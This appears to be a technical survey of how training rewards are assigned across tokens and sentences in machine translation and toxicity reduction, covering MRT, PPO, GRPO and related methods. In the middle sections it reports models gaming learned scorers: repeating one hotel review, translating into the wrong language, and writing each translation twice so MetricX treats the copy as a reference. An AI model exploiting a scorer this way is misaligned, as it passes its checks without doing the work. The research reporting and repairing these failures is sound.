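Wang and Sennrich trained German–English systems on medical text and tested them on text from computing, law, the Koran and subtitles. After ordinary likelihood training, they continued with MRT, sampling four candidates for each source sentence and using one minus smoothed BLEU as the loss. They did this with and without label smoothing, a variant of likelihood training that reserves a little of the target probability for tokens other than the correct one.

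For each system, two native German speakers rated the fluency and adequacy of 500 translations from other domains. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source.

| Training | Hallucinations, other domains | BLEU, other domains | BLEU, medical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 35% | 9.7 | 58.3 |
| Likelihood, then MRT | 29% | 10.2 | 58.4 |
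| Likelihood with label smoothing | 33% | 11.2 | 58.9 |
| Likelihood with label smoothing, then MRT | 26% | 12.0 | 58.8 |

Both reductions in hallucinations are statistically significant. On medical text, the likelihood-trained systems hallucinated in only 1 or 2 per cent of cases and BLEU barely changed, so a developer who tested only on that text would have seen no reason to use MRT.

Label smoothing raised BLEU in the other domains by 1.5 points, more than MRT did, but reduced hallucinations by only two percentage points. MRT therefore seems to reduce hallucinations by more than its general improvement to translations would explain. MRT's effect on BLEU was less consistent in a second experiment, from German into Romansh, a small Swiss language. It raised BLEU outside the training domain by 0.7 points with label smoothing but by only 0.1 without it.

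Some of the reduction may come from the definition, because an output that is no longer fluent no longer counts as a hallucination. After MRT, the sentence about those who deny the truth became "Do not apply to dleugner", where the last word is a mangled copy of the German "Ableugner" (denier). The raters found this less fluent than "Do not drive or use machines". Wang and Sennrich report that some translations gained adequacy and others lost fluency, but not how many there were of each. They prefer the mangled version to a complete hallucination, which is reasonable because a reader can at least see that something has gone wrong.

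The ratings were also noisy, with the two raters agreeing on adequacy in 82 per cent of cases and on fluency in 66 per cent. Random disagreement would normally make a difference between two systems harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have created one.

### Probabilities after the first few words

Wang and Sennrich link these hallucinations to the pattern described earlier, in which the likelihood-trained system clearly favoured a correct translation over a random medical sentence only at the first few words. MRT raised the probabilities of later words in both, but more in the correct translations, so the system came to favour them at those words too.

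Small gaps in token probability compound because the probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities. If each of 20 later tokens in the correct translation is 10 per cent more probable than its counterpart in the random sentence, the correct translation becomes almost seven times as probable.

The lack of such a gap after likelihood training also helps to explain why beam search gives worse results once it keeps more than a certain number of partial translations, an old puzzle because keeping more should help. With a narrow beam, a hallucination tends to drop out early because its first words are improbable. A wide beam keeps it long enough to catch up with a correct translation, because its later words are about as probable as the correct ones. The table shows the share of hallucinations in other domains for three beam sizes.

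| Training | Beam of 1 | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Likelihood, then MRT | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Likelihood with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| Likelihood with label smoothing, then MRT | 24% | 26% | 32% |

MRT lowered the figure in every column. None of the four differences for beams of 1 and 50 was statistically significant on its own, because raters saw only 200 outputs per system at those beam sizes.

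In the same table, narrowing the beam from 4 to 1, which requires no new training, reduced hallucinations about as much as MRT did at a beam of 4 (to 28 and 27 per cent, against 29 and 26). A good part of the hallucination rate therefore evidently depends on how the system searches for a translation. MRT was still the better choice, because it raised BLEU, whereas narrowing the beam lowered it by 0.6 to 0.8 points.

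### Reliance on the source sentence

A system that hallucinates seems to continue its own text while making little use of the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) measured this directly in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. Their method takes the logit of the most likely next token and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it. The total stays constant, so the shares that reach the source sentence and the translation so far always add up to one.

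They applied the method to English–French systems trained on a million sentence pairs. To imitate a translation that has started badly, they gave each system the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. In the likelihood-trained system, the source's share dropped sharply after even one unrelated token. Of the four systems, the source's share stayed largest in the one trained with MRT, where it was also concentrated on the fewest source words.

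Voita and colleagues trained another of the four systems with the token-level likelihood loss but replaced 10 per cent of the target tokens with random ones during training. This system also relied more on the source than the baseline did, though less than the MRT system. It had learned to predict the next word after text that contained mistakes, without any score for the complete translation. When they corrupted the source instead, reliance on the source fell. Training on more data increased it, again with no change in the objective.

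When the systems continued their own translations, MRT made them more selective about which source words they used, while random replacement made them draw on more of the source sentence. Voita and colleagues did not count hallucinations in this experiment, and their measure includes only evidence in favour of the predicted token, so a larger share for the source suggests faithfulness but does not prove it.

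### Training pairs that do not match

Mistakes in the training data can also teach a system to ignore the source. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training*, used abstracts of medical papers in which some English sentences begin with a bracketed article title that is missing from the German. In one pair, the English is the title of a survey of nurses followed by "Background", while the German says that industry increasingly courts nurses. Likelihood training raises the probability of every word in such a reference, including words the source doesn't support. The resulting system translated a bracketed title about work strain and sleep quality as "Zusammenfassung" ("Summary"), but after MRT it translated the title itself.

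Saunders and Byrne used document-level MRT, in which the model samples eight translations for each sentence in a training batch. The method groups these samples into "documents", each with one translation of every source sentence, and computes a single BLEU score for each document. A translation's weight in the update depends on the scores of the documents that contain it. Credit assignment is therefore even coarser than in ordinary MRT, because a bad translation can get credit for good ones in the same document. But one unusual sample affects the score less, which is useful with small datasets. Theirs had only about 29,000 sentence pairs for German and 68,000 for Spanish.

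MRT uses the same mismatched references as likelihood training. It should still cope with them better, plausibly because it learns only from differences between candidates. When a reference has little to do with its source, all the model's candidates score about equally badly, so none gets much weight. The likelihood loss, however, is largest for these references because the model assigns them low probability.

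MRT raised BLEU on the validation data by up to 0.8 points. Deleting the pairs with bracketed titles, about 4 per cent of the data, helped when translating German into English but hurt in the other direction. BLEU can't show whether hallucinations became rarer, and Saunders and Byrne did not count them. They point out that where the human reference also lacks the title, leaving it out does not lower a system's BLEU score.

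One of their examples shows how hard it is to judge the improvement. The English source is the title of a study on the effectiveness of compression garments for elite canoeists. The likelihood-trained system's German translation mentioned the study but left out the garments. The MRT system's translation included them but added a claim that isn't in the title, that the study "led to" the garments' effectiveness.

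### What else changed along with the objective

MRT differed from the baseline by scoring complete translations and by training on translations sampled from the model. Wang and Sennrich attribute the benefit to reduced exposure bias, which relates to the second difference. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on correct text and generating from the model's own output. They did not apply a token-level loss to the same samples, which would have separated the effects of the two differences.

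Other results suggest that much of the benefit comes from the training text. Random replacement increased reliance on the source under a token-level loss. Earlier, Edunov and colleagues found that nearly two thirds of MRT's gain in BLEU depended on regenerating the candidates during training.

The training data supports the same conclusion, because MRT used only medical sentences, on which the systems seldom hallucinated. The candidates were random samples, which are worse than beam search results, so they may have included more hallucinations than the final translations did. Still, most BLEU differences between candidates must have come from ordinary errors, such as a wrong noun or a missing phrase. The systems therefore had few chances to learn from penalties on translations unrelated to the source. More probably, they learned to keep following the source after an imperfect start, and this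 carried over to subtitles and legal text.

If that is right, the whole-output score mattered mainly because it allowed training on sampled text. Once the model's output differs from the reference, the reference no longer gives a correct next word, but a metric can still rate the finished sentence.

Even with MRT, about a quarter of the best system's translations outside medicine were still hallucinations at a beam of 4. Earlier researchers had combined three other techniques on the same data, without MRT, and reached 13.1 BLEU in the other domains. Wang and Sennrich, who reached 12.0 with MRT, expected it to work alongside those techniques but left the combination to future work.

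### Hotel reviews for every source sentence

BLEU only counts shared words, so a metric that compares meanings might give better results. BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation, given the translation and a reference. It agrees with human ratings better than BLEU does. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used BLEURT and several other metrics as the score in MRT.

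They trained systems to translate in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, then continued training with MRT on one metric at a time, using 12 candidates per sentence. Most runs stayed stable. But when they trained the English–German system on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15 per cent while its BLEU score fell to zero and its score on COMET, another neural metric, fell below zero.

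The trained system produced the same German hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. The review says that the hotel's location was excellent and the staff obliging, then repeats this in slightly different words. Another 386 translations were almost identical to it, so the two versions made up more than a third of the output. BLEURT scores the review 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

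MRT on BLEU had made this kind of hallucination rarer, and MRT assigned credit the same way here. The objective worked as defined, but the score it used didn't measure faithfulness. The hotel reviews scored better than the other candidates, so every token in them received credit for raising the score.

Yan and colleagues found two conditions behind the collapse. The training corpus contains many hotel reviews with nearly the same wording, so the system produces such sentences easily. BLEURT was trained on a large amount of artificial data and on data derived from translation corpora, and they suggest that this made it score the same sentences too highly. The problem occurred only when translating out of English.

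A metric called BARTScore failed differently. When Yan and colleagues trained the German–English system on it, the most frequent outputs were long repetitions of "Mallorca!" BARTScore rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, so repetitive text can score well because it is easy to predict.

MRT offers no way back from such a state, because it learns nothing from a sentence once all the candidates are the same review.

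Yan and colleagues repaired the training in two ways. One was to mix MRT with the ordinary likelihood loss:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathcal R+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{ML}}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU stayed steady and the neural metrics rose. The likelihood loss grows without limit as the reference translation becomes improbable, so the system can't give all its probability to hotel reviews. This loss also still provides a gradient when all the candidates have the same score. Stopping pure MRT before the collapse gave larger gains on the neural metrics but lowered BLEU.

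The other repair was to train on a combination of metrics. Adding either COMET or BERTScore, which compares the words of the two sentences by meaning, prevented the collapse. COMET, like BLEURT, gives one score to a whole sentence, so word-level information can't be essential. It is enough to add a second metric that doesn't share the first one's weakness. Yan and colleagues, however, present the repairs mainly as ways of bringing in word-level information.

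Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the translations by the entropy of the output sentences. The human references have an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so practically no sentence occurs twice. Training with BLEURT alone lowered the entropy to 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally likely sentences. Both combinations restored it to 11.55. However, no human raters judged the repaired translations, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't reveal a weakness that all the metrics share.

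### Hallucinations in large language models

Large language models also hallucinate when translating. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) describe them as more prone to it than traditional translation systems. But the model they studied, ALMA-7B-R, a language model tuned for translation, rarely hallucinated. An automatic detector found hallucinations in 0.127 per cent of its translations of English news sentences, compared with 1.743 per cent for NLLB-3.3B, a dedicated translation network.

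Rare hallucinations are hard to remove by sampling. At a rate of 0.127 per cent, only about one in a hundred groups of eight samples contains a hallucination to penalise. Tang and colleagues therefore had the model translate 27 million sentences into five languages, kept the translations that the detector flagged, and searched further samples for a better version of each. This produced about 16,600 pairs. They then trained the model on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which widens the probability gap between the better and the worse translation, and added a likelihood loss on the better one. The hallucination rate fell to 0.005 per cent.

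They also trained with each part of the loss separately. The table gives the number of hallucinations in half a million translations into each language.

| Training (Tang and colleagues) | Czech | German | Icelandic | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 202 | 47 | 384 | 186 | 2,178 |
| Likelihood loss only | 216 | 124 | 441 | 127 | 931 |
| Preference loss only | 10 | 5 | 72 | 83,836 | 174 |
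| Both | 7 | 1 | 37 | 2 | 73 |

In four languages, the preference loss, which compares whole outputs, removed most hallucinations by itself. Likelihood training on good translations made hallucination slightly or considerably worse in three of these languages. In Russian, the preference loss alone ruined the model, but adding the likelihood loss prevented this. The likelihood loss had similarly kept Yan and colleagues' system from producing hotel reviews.

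Tang and colleagues used the same detector to choose the training pairs and to count the remaining hallucinations, which may exaggerate the reduction, although they confirmed it with a separate detector of repeated phrases. When they set the main detector to also flag less extreme cases, the reduction shrank from 96 to 75 per cent. Between 58 and 86 per cent of the original hallucinations, depending on the language, contained repeated phrases. Many were therefore unlike the short, fluent mistranslation "Do not pass it".

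### Rewards without reference translations

Researchers have also returned to rewards for sampled translations. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) describes a growing body of work applying GRPO, which assigns credit in much the same way as MRT, to translation by large language models, with rewards such as BLEU and COMET. Many developers now use quality estimation, in which a neural network rates a translation against the source alone. This lets them train on text that nobody has translated, but leaves them without a reference translation for detecting the network's mistakes.

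In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, on ratings from MetricX, a leading quality-estimation network. MetricX barely penalises translations in the wrong language. In one English-to-Chinese example, a Korean translation scored −2.36 on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best), and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. After training on these ratings alone, the model produced 92 per cent of its translations in the wrong language.

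Training a smaller model exposed another weakness. MetricX can also score a translation against a reference, which comes after the translation in its input. The smaller model learned to write every translation twice, and MetricX treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward by giving the lowest score, −25, to any translation in the wrong language and adding a word-alignment score to the rating of all others. The word-alignment score is based on matching source and translated words by meaning, and it falls when the translation omits or adds something. In the table, spBLEU is a version of BLEU for many languages, and length is in tokens.

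| Reward (Liu and colleagues) | Wrong language | Average length | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | – |

The language check solved only the most obvious problem. Without word alignment, the translations were still much too long and matched the references less well than before training, although their scores on xCOMET, another neural metric, rose. Human raters compared the final model with the original on two language pairs. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the final model in 42 per cent of cases and the original in 24 per cent. For English–Kannada, they preferred the final model in 51 per cent and the original in 10 per cent.

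Liu and colleagues also ran a comparison that was missing from the earlier work on MRT. They sampled 32 translations per sentence, picked the best according to their full reward, and trained the original model on these by maximum likelihood. This raised average spBLEU from 17.3 to 18.8, while GRPO with the same reward raised it to 19.5. On xCOMET, the corresponding scores were 65.0, 67.3 and 71.3. Selecting good translations once therefore achieved 70 per cent of GRPO's gain on spBLEU but only 36 per cent on xCOMET. Because both methods used the same reward, the rest of GRPO's gain probably comes from sampling afresh as the model changes and from learning from bad translations as well as good ones.

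Other developers have added similar safeguards. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) also withholds the reward from translations in the wrong language. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) gives equal weight to MetricX and a metric based on shared characters and words, and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) adds a penalty on repetition because outputs became repetitive late in reinforcement learning.

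### Returning to rewards for single tokens

When a model is trained on its own translations with a neural scorer, researchers can vary the unit that receives the reward without changing anything else. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*. They used xCOMET, which can score a whole translation or predict which words are wrong and whether each error is minor, major or critical. They report that token-level rewards improved translation quality, by both automatic metrics and human ratings, and made training more stable than sentence-level rewards did.

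This is evidence against the view that whole-output rewards are always better, but it concerns translation errors in general. Marking words should help less with hallucinations. If a scorer marks all of "Do not pass it" as a critical error, every token gets the same penalty, as it would from a single sentence score. If a translation leaves out a clause, there is no wrong word to mark. In the basic formula that Ramos and colleagues use, each token also receives only its own reward, so an opening that leads to a mistake is not penalized for it.

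The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a Google method that combines sequence-level and token-level rewards. It spreads the reward for the whole translation evenly over its tokens, then adds separate rewards for words that a second model has marked as errors, "for improved credit assignment". Professional translators found fewer or less serious errors than in the original Gemma 3 model for seven of ten language pairs, and about the same for the two into German. From Japanese into English, the new model did worse, with an error score of 13.4 against 11.6, because it mistranslated more names. The report does not compare the method with and without token-level rewards, and the new model also had additional supervised training, so the results don't show which part helped or why name errors increased.

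## Reinforcement learning against toxic text: one reward per output or per sentence

A toxicity classifier can score a text of any length, so its scores can be used to reward a whole output or each sentence in it. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared the two options in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, keeping nearly everything else the same. Both versions started from GPT-2 large, used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and took their rewards from the Perspective API, which rates a text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web that easily lead GPT-2 to write toxic continuations.

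Rewarding only the finished text was already an established approach. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained a small GPT-2 with a single reward, given after the last word. To compute the advantage, they subtracted from it the reward for the model's most likely continuation of the same prompt.

### The same classifier with two reward schemes

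Wu and colleagues trained with PPO. In each round, the model writes a batch of outputs, the scorer rates them, and a second network, the value network, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the reward that followed minus this prediction.

PPO then updates the model several times on the same batch. This saves the cost of writing new outputs, but the later updates use text from a slightly older model. PPO therefore tracks how far each token's probability has moved since the model wrote the batch,

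$$\rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

and maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer endpoint. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a negative advantage contributes no further gradient once its probability has fallen by a fifth.

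Let $P$ be the toxicity score. With one reward per output, the text $y$ earns $1-P(y)$ at its last token. With sentence rewards, the classifier scores the text again after every sentence, and sentence $j$ earns

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})-P(y_1,\dots,y_j),$$

which is negative if the sentence makes the text more toxic.

For each test prompt, Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations and took the highest toxicity score. The table shows the average of these scores, with perplexity under a larger GPT-2 as a rough measure of fluency. GeDi and DExperts are earlier methods that steer token choice during generation without changing the model.

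| System (Wu and colleagues) | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, untrained | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| PPO, one reward per output | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| PPO, sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Averaged over three runs, one reward per output lowered toxicity by 32 per cent and raised perplexity by 23 per cent, while one reward per sentence lowered toxicity by 58 per cent and left perplexity almost unchanged. Sentence rewards also lowered toxicity faster during training, but they require more classifier calls per output.

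The Perspective API supplied the rewards and also scored the test outputs, so some of both reductions may be specific to that classifier. Faal and colleagues point out that toxicity classifiers often wrongly flag text that mentions groups such as Muslims or Black people, and that training on these scores makes a model less likely to mention them. Sentence rewards would apply the mistaken penalty to the sentence that mentions the group, so the model might learn this avoidance faster too.

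### Rewards that add up to the same score

Sentence rewards don't change the goal of training. Suppose an output has three sentences, and the toxicity of the text so far is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.7 after the second and 0.4 after the third. If an empty text counts as 0, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and +0.3, which add up to −0.4. The single reward for the same output is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the two totals differ by 1 for every output.

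The two totals differ by exactly 1, as they would for any output, because every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. An output that earns more than another under one scheme therefore also earns more under the other, provided that training doesn't discount later rewards.

With a perfect value network, even the advantages would be the same. Suppose the expected toxicity of the finished text is 0.2 at the start, 0.25 after the first sentence and 0.65 after the second. The table shows the calculation at the start of each sentence.

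| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward: still to come | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One reward: correct prediction | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| **One reward: advantage** | **−0.2** | **−0.15** | **+0.25** |
| Sentence rewards: still to come | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Sentence rewards: correct prediction | −0.2 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| **Sentence rewards: advantage** | **−0.2** | **−0.15** | **+0.25** |

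The difference between the schemes must therefore come from errors in the value network. Suppose the network has learned only the average and predicts it everywhere. With one reward, it predicts 0.8, and all three sentences get an advantage of −0.2, including the last one, which made the text less toxic. With sentence rewards, it predicts −0.2, and the advantages are −0.2, −0.1 and +0.5. The last sentence now gets credit for the improvement, although the network is no better than before.

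Wu and colleagues suggest that sentence-level rewards work better because they locate the toxic content. This fits the calculation, since the classifier supplies information that the value network would otherwise have to learn. Their value network was also at a disadvantage because memory limits forced them to build it from the smallest GPT-2 instead of GPT-2 large. A better value network should narrow the gap between the two schemes.

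### Harms that a later sentence creates or cancels

The outputs in this experiment had at most 48 tokens, usually two or three sentences, so rewarding each sentence gave two or three rewards instead of one. Per-sentence rewards could help more with longer answers, where a single reward covers more harmless text, but the classifier must also judge longer and more complicated passages.

Because the classifier reads all the text so far, sentence rewards can capture a harm that only a later sentence creates. For example, if the model writes "Pour some bleach into a bucket. Now add the ammonia.", a good scorer for dangerous advice would give 0 after the first sentence and 1 after the second, so the rewards would be 0 and −1. The −1 comes after the model writes "bleach", so PPO can assign part of the penalty to that word. Korbak and colleagues' labels, which score each sentence separately, could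 not capture this harm.

A later sentence can also cancel an apparent harm. In "Some videos tell you to mix bleach with ammonia. Never do this, because it makes a poisonous gas", the danger score might be 0.6 after the first sentence and 0.1 after the second. The rewards of −0.6 and +0.5 then add up to −0.1, so the model receives only a small penalty for the whole warning. The model also can't gain anything by writing an insult and then apologising for it, because the total depends only on the final score. If training rewarded each improvement without penalising the decline before it, the model could earn reward by adding insults and then apologising for them.

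If a length limit cuts off the output before "Never do this", both schemes treat the warning as dangerous advice. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the formulas for both schemes also apply the classifier only to the continuation, so a continuation that completes an insult begun in the prompt could look harmless.

Some faults, such as recommending bleach without warning against mixing it with ammonia, can't be traced to any one sentence. In a further experiment on long answers to factual questions, Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark irrelevant passages, false statements and missing information. The annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on which sentences contained a false statement. They could assign missing information only to the answer as a whole, and the model received a single reward for completeness at the end.

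Training on these three kinds of feedback reduced all three kinds of error more than training on overall preferences between answers did. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finer credit assignment, because the two methods also used different information from the annotators.

### One advantage for a whole answer

GRPO does without a value network and compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. Answer $i$ gets the advantage

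$$A_i=\frac{R(x,y_i)-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. GRPO uses PPO's clipped objective with this one number as the advantage of every token in the answer. If the output with toxicity scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 has a below-average reward, all three of its sentences become less probable, including the one that improved it.

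Dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty larger when the harm is rarer. Suppose safe answers earn 1 and harmful ones 0. If one answer in a group of eight is harmful, it has an advantage of −2.65. If four are harmful, each has an advantage of −1. The larger penalty partly makes up for the small number of harmful examples once the harm has become rare.

GRPO also averages over the tokens of each answer, so a token in a 500-token answer gets a tenth of the weight of one in a 50-token answer. GRPO therefore penalizes a harmful instruction less when it appears in a long answer. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar division by length in mathematics training and found that the model did better without it.

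Giving every token equal credit is correct on average but noisy, as the two-word example showed. *InT* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, warns that this noise can keep the model from making meaningful progress when solutions have hundreds of steps.

### Credit from the scores of unfinished answers

Sentence rewards can become token rewards if the scorer rates the text after every token. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, did this with an ordinary reward model, the kind of network that developers train on human preferences to rate complete answers. Token $t$ gets the reward

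$$r_t=R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{<t}).$$

These rewards add up to the score of the complete answer minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every answer, so the goal again stays unchanged. The method takes little extra compute, because the reward model already computes an internal representation at every token and can turn each one into a score. But it was trained to score only complete answers, so its scores for half-finished sentences may be unreliable.

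Li and colleagues tested the method on safety with two scorers, one for helpfulness and one for harm. They combined the scores using either fixed weights or a weight that adjusted during training. The table gives the share of answers that the harm scorer rated safe and the share of comparisons that each model lost against its own starting point. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, with instructions to put harmlessness first.

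| Training (Li and colleagues) | Safe, one reward | Safe, token rewards | Lost, one reward | Lost, token rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, PPO, fixed weights | 50.3% | 54.9% | 23.0% | 23.5% |
| LLaMA, PPO, adjusted weight | 67.2% | 67.3% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| LLaMA, leave-one-out, fixed weights | 44.2% | 37.0% | 27.0% | 24.5% |
| LLaMA 3, PPO, fixed weights | 58.2% | 65.3% | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| LLaMA 3, PPO, adjusted weight | 51.6% | 57.3% | 21.5% | 29.0% |

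According to the harm scorer, token rewards made the model safer in four of five cases, though in one of the four the gain was negligible. In the fifth, which used the leave-one-out method that Ahmadian and colleagues recommend, the answers became less safe than before reinforcement learning (37.0 against 45.1 per cent), while their helpfulness score rose sharply. Two reward schemes with the same goal can evidently produce quite different models after limited training.

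GPT-4's ratings often differed from the harm scorer's. GPT-4 rated the model slightly better with token rewards under leave-one-out training, but worse in the last row. All of its percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 comparisons per model, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards on a general question-answering task and corrected the last reward to keep the total the same. Training still worked better than with a single reward. The placement of credit may still matter, because random errors average out over many answers, but a reward model that consistently penalized the word "bleach" would make the same mistake every time.

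### Credit from new continuations

VinePPO replaces PPO's value network with sampling. As Zhang describes it, the method returns to a point inside an answer, has the model write several new continuations from there, and averages their rewards. The advantage is the original answer's reward minus this average.

VinePPO deals better with text that a later sentence will correct. A scorer that rates unfinished text may already rate "Mixing the bleach with the ammonia" as dangerous. If the model nearly always continues with "makes a poisonous gas", nearly all the continuations sampled in VinePPO are warnings and earn good rewards. VinePPO's estimate accounts for what the model is likely to write next, whereas the method of Li and colleagues rates only the text written so far.

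The drawback is the amount of computation required. Sampling eight continuations from every token of a 500-token answer would take 4,000 extra continuations, while sampling eight from each of 25 sentences would take 200. Rare harms require many more. If "bleach" leads to "ammonia" only 1 per cent of the time, all eight continuations from "bleach" will be safe in 92 per cent of cases, and the estimated risk will be zero.

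VinePPO did better than ordinary PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, where checking the final answer gives a reliable reward. Zhang found no systematic study of whether developers with a fixed computing budget get better results from many answers with equal credit or from fewer answers with carefully assigned credit.

### Credit from the reward model's gradients

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, keep GRPO's single advantage but spread it unevenly over the answer. Their method, DATC, uses the gradient of the reward model to estimate how the score would change if other tokens stood at a given position. From this it calculates $d_t$, the estimated effect on the reward of making the chosen token more probable. Each token's advantage is then

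$$\tilde A_t=A\,w_t,\qquad w_t=T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s}e^{A d_s/\tau}},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights become. The weights average one, and in the main experiments they stay between a quarter and four. Every token of a bad answer therefore still gets a penalty, but the largest penalties go to tokens whose removal should help most.

In one example, a question gave too little information to identify a search engine, but the model answered "Google", and the method penalized that word heavily. If the model recommended mixing bleach with ammonia, "ammonia" should get a heavy penalty if the likely alternatives are safe, and a lighter one if the main alternative is "vinegar", which is also dangerous to mix with bleach. However, the estimate is linear and keeps the rest of the answer fixed, so it only approximates the strict test of replacing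 a token and letting the model continue.

DATC had a higher average than GRPO on every measure for all four starting models and needed 6 to 9 per cent more processor time. The gain was largest for the base version of Qwen3-14B, which had only been lightly trained on instructions. For the fully instruction-trained version, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, rose only from 72.8 to 73.7 per cent, less than the typical variation between runs. The table compares several ways of weighting tokens on the base version. Arena-Hard is a similar test with harder prompts.

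| Weighting (Hu and colleagues) | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Win rate, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (GRPO) | 37.4% | 28.5% |
| Differences between prefix scores (RED) | 13.2% | 22.3% |
| DATC | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| DATC weights in random order | 32.6% | 27.0% |

Shuffling the weights within each answer gave worse results than equal weights did, which is good evidence that the weights have to fall on the right tokens. The poor result for RED conflicts with Li and colleagues' own experiments. Implementation details could explain it. For example, if each token received only its own change in score, "bleach" would no longer receive part of the penalty for a later "ammonia". Chance may also have contributed, since repeated runs are unusual in this field, and only one of the 15 papers on credit assignment in reasoning that Zhang checked reported them.

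These tests measured general preference, not safety. Unlike schemes whose rewards add up to the whole score, DATC's updates do not, on average, follow the gradient of the expected reward exactly, because its weights depend on both the token and the answer's advantage. If the reward model's gradient points to the wrong word, more samples will not correct the error.

### When token-by-token correction is accurate

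When an older version of the model wrote the answers, GRPO combines a reward for the whole answer with a separate correction for each token. In December 2025 Zheng and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, derived the first-order approximation behind this practice. The exact correction is the product of the token ratios $\rho_t$, and writing each ratio as $1+\delta_t$ gives

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t,$$

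as long as the changes are so small that products such as $\delta_1\delta_2$ hardly matter. The right-hand side leads to the usual token-level objective. If the current model has just written the answers, every $\delta_t$ is zero and the two objectives have exactly the same gradient. Correcting token by token then does nothing to distort the credit.

The neglected products matter especially for harms that come from combinations. In the two-word example, the probability of harm is $pq$, where $p$ is the probability of "bleach" and $q$ is the probability of "ammonia" after it. If training lowers both from 0.5 to 0.4, $pq$ falls by 0.09, and the approximation gives 0.10. If training lowers both from 0.5 to 0.1, $pq$ falls by 0.24, but the approximation gives 0.40, which is more than the original 0.25. The approximation counts the full benefit of avoiding each word, although avoiding one leaves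 less harm to prevent by avoiding the other.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact error for outputs of any length. Its formula multiplies the change at each token by the combined change at all later tokens, so longer outputs leave more room for error. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the classical formula to a 4,096-token answer when the two versions of the model differ very slightly at each token. The formula allows an error of up to 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. The real error may be far smaller, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

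Zheng and colleagues identify two reasons the approximation fails in practice. One is staleness, which arises when developers update the model several times on the same batch. The other is that developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same model. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks the model uses, and so change the probability considerably.

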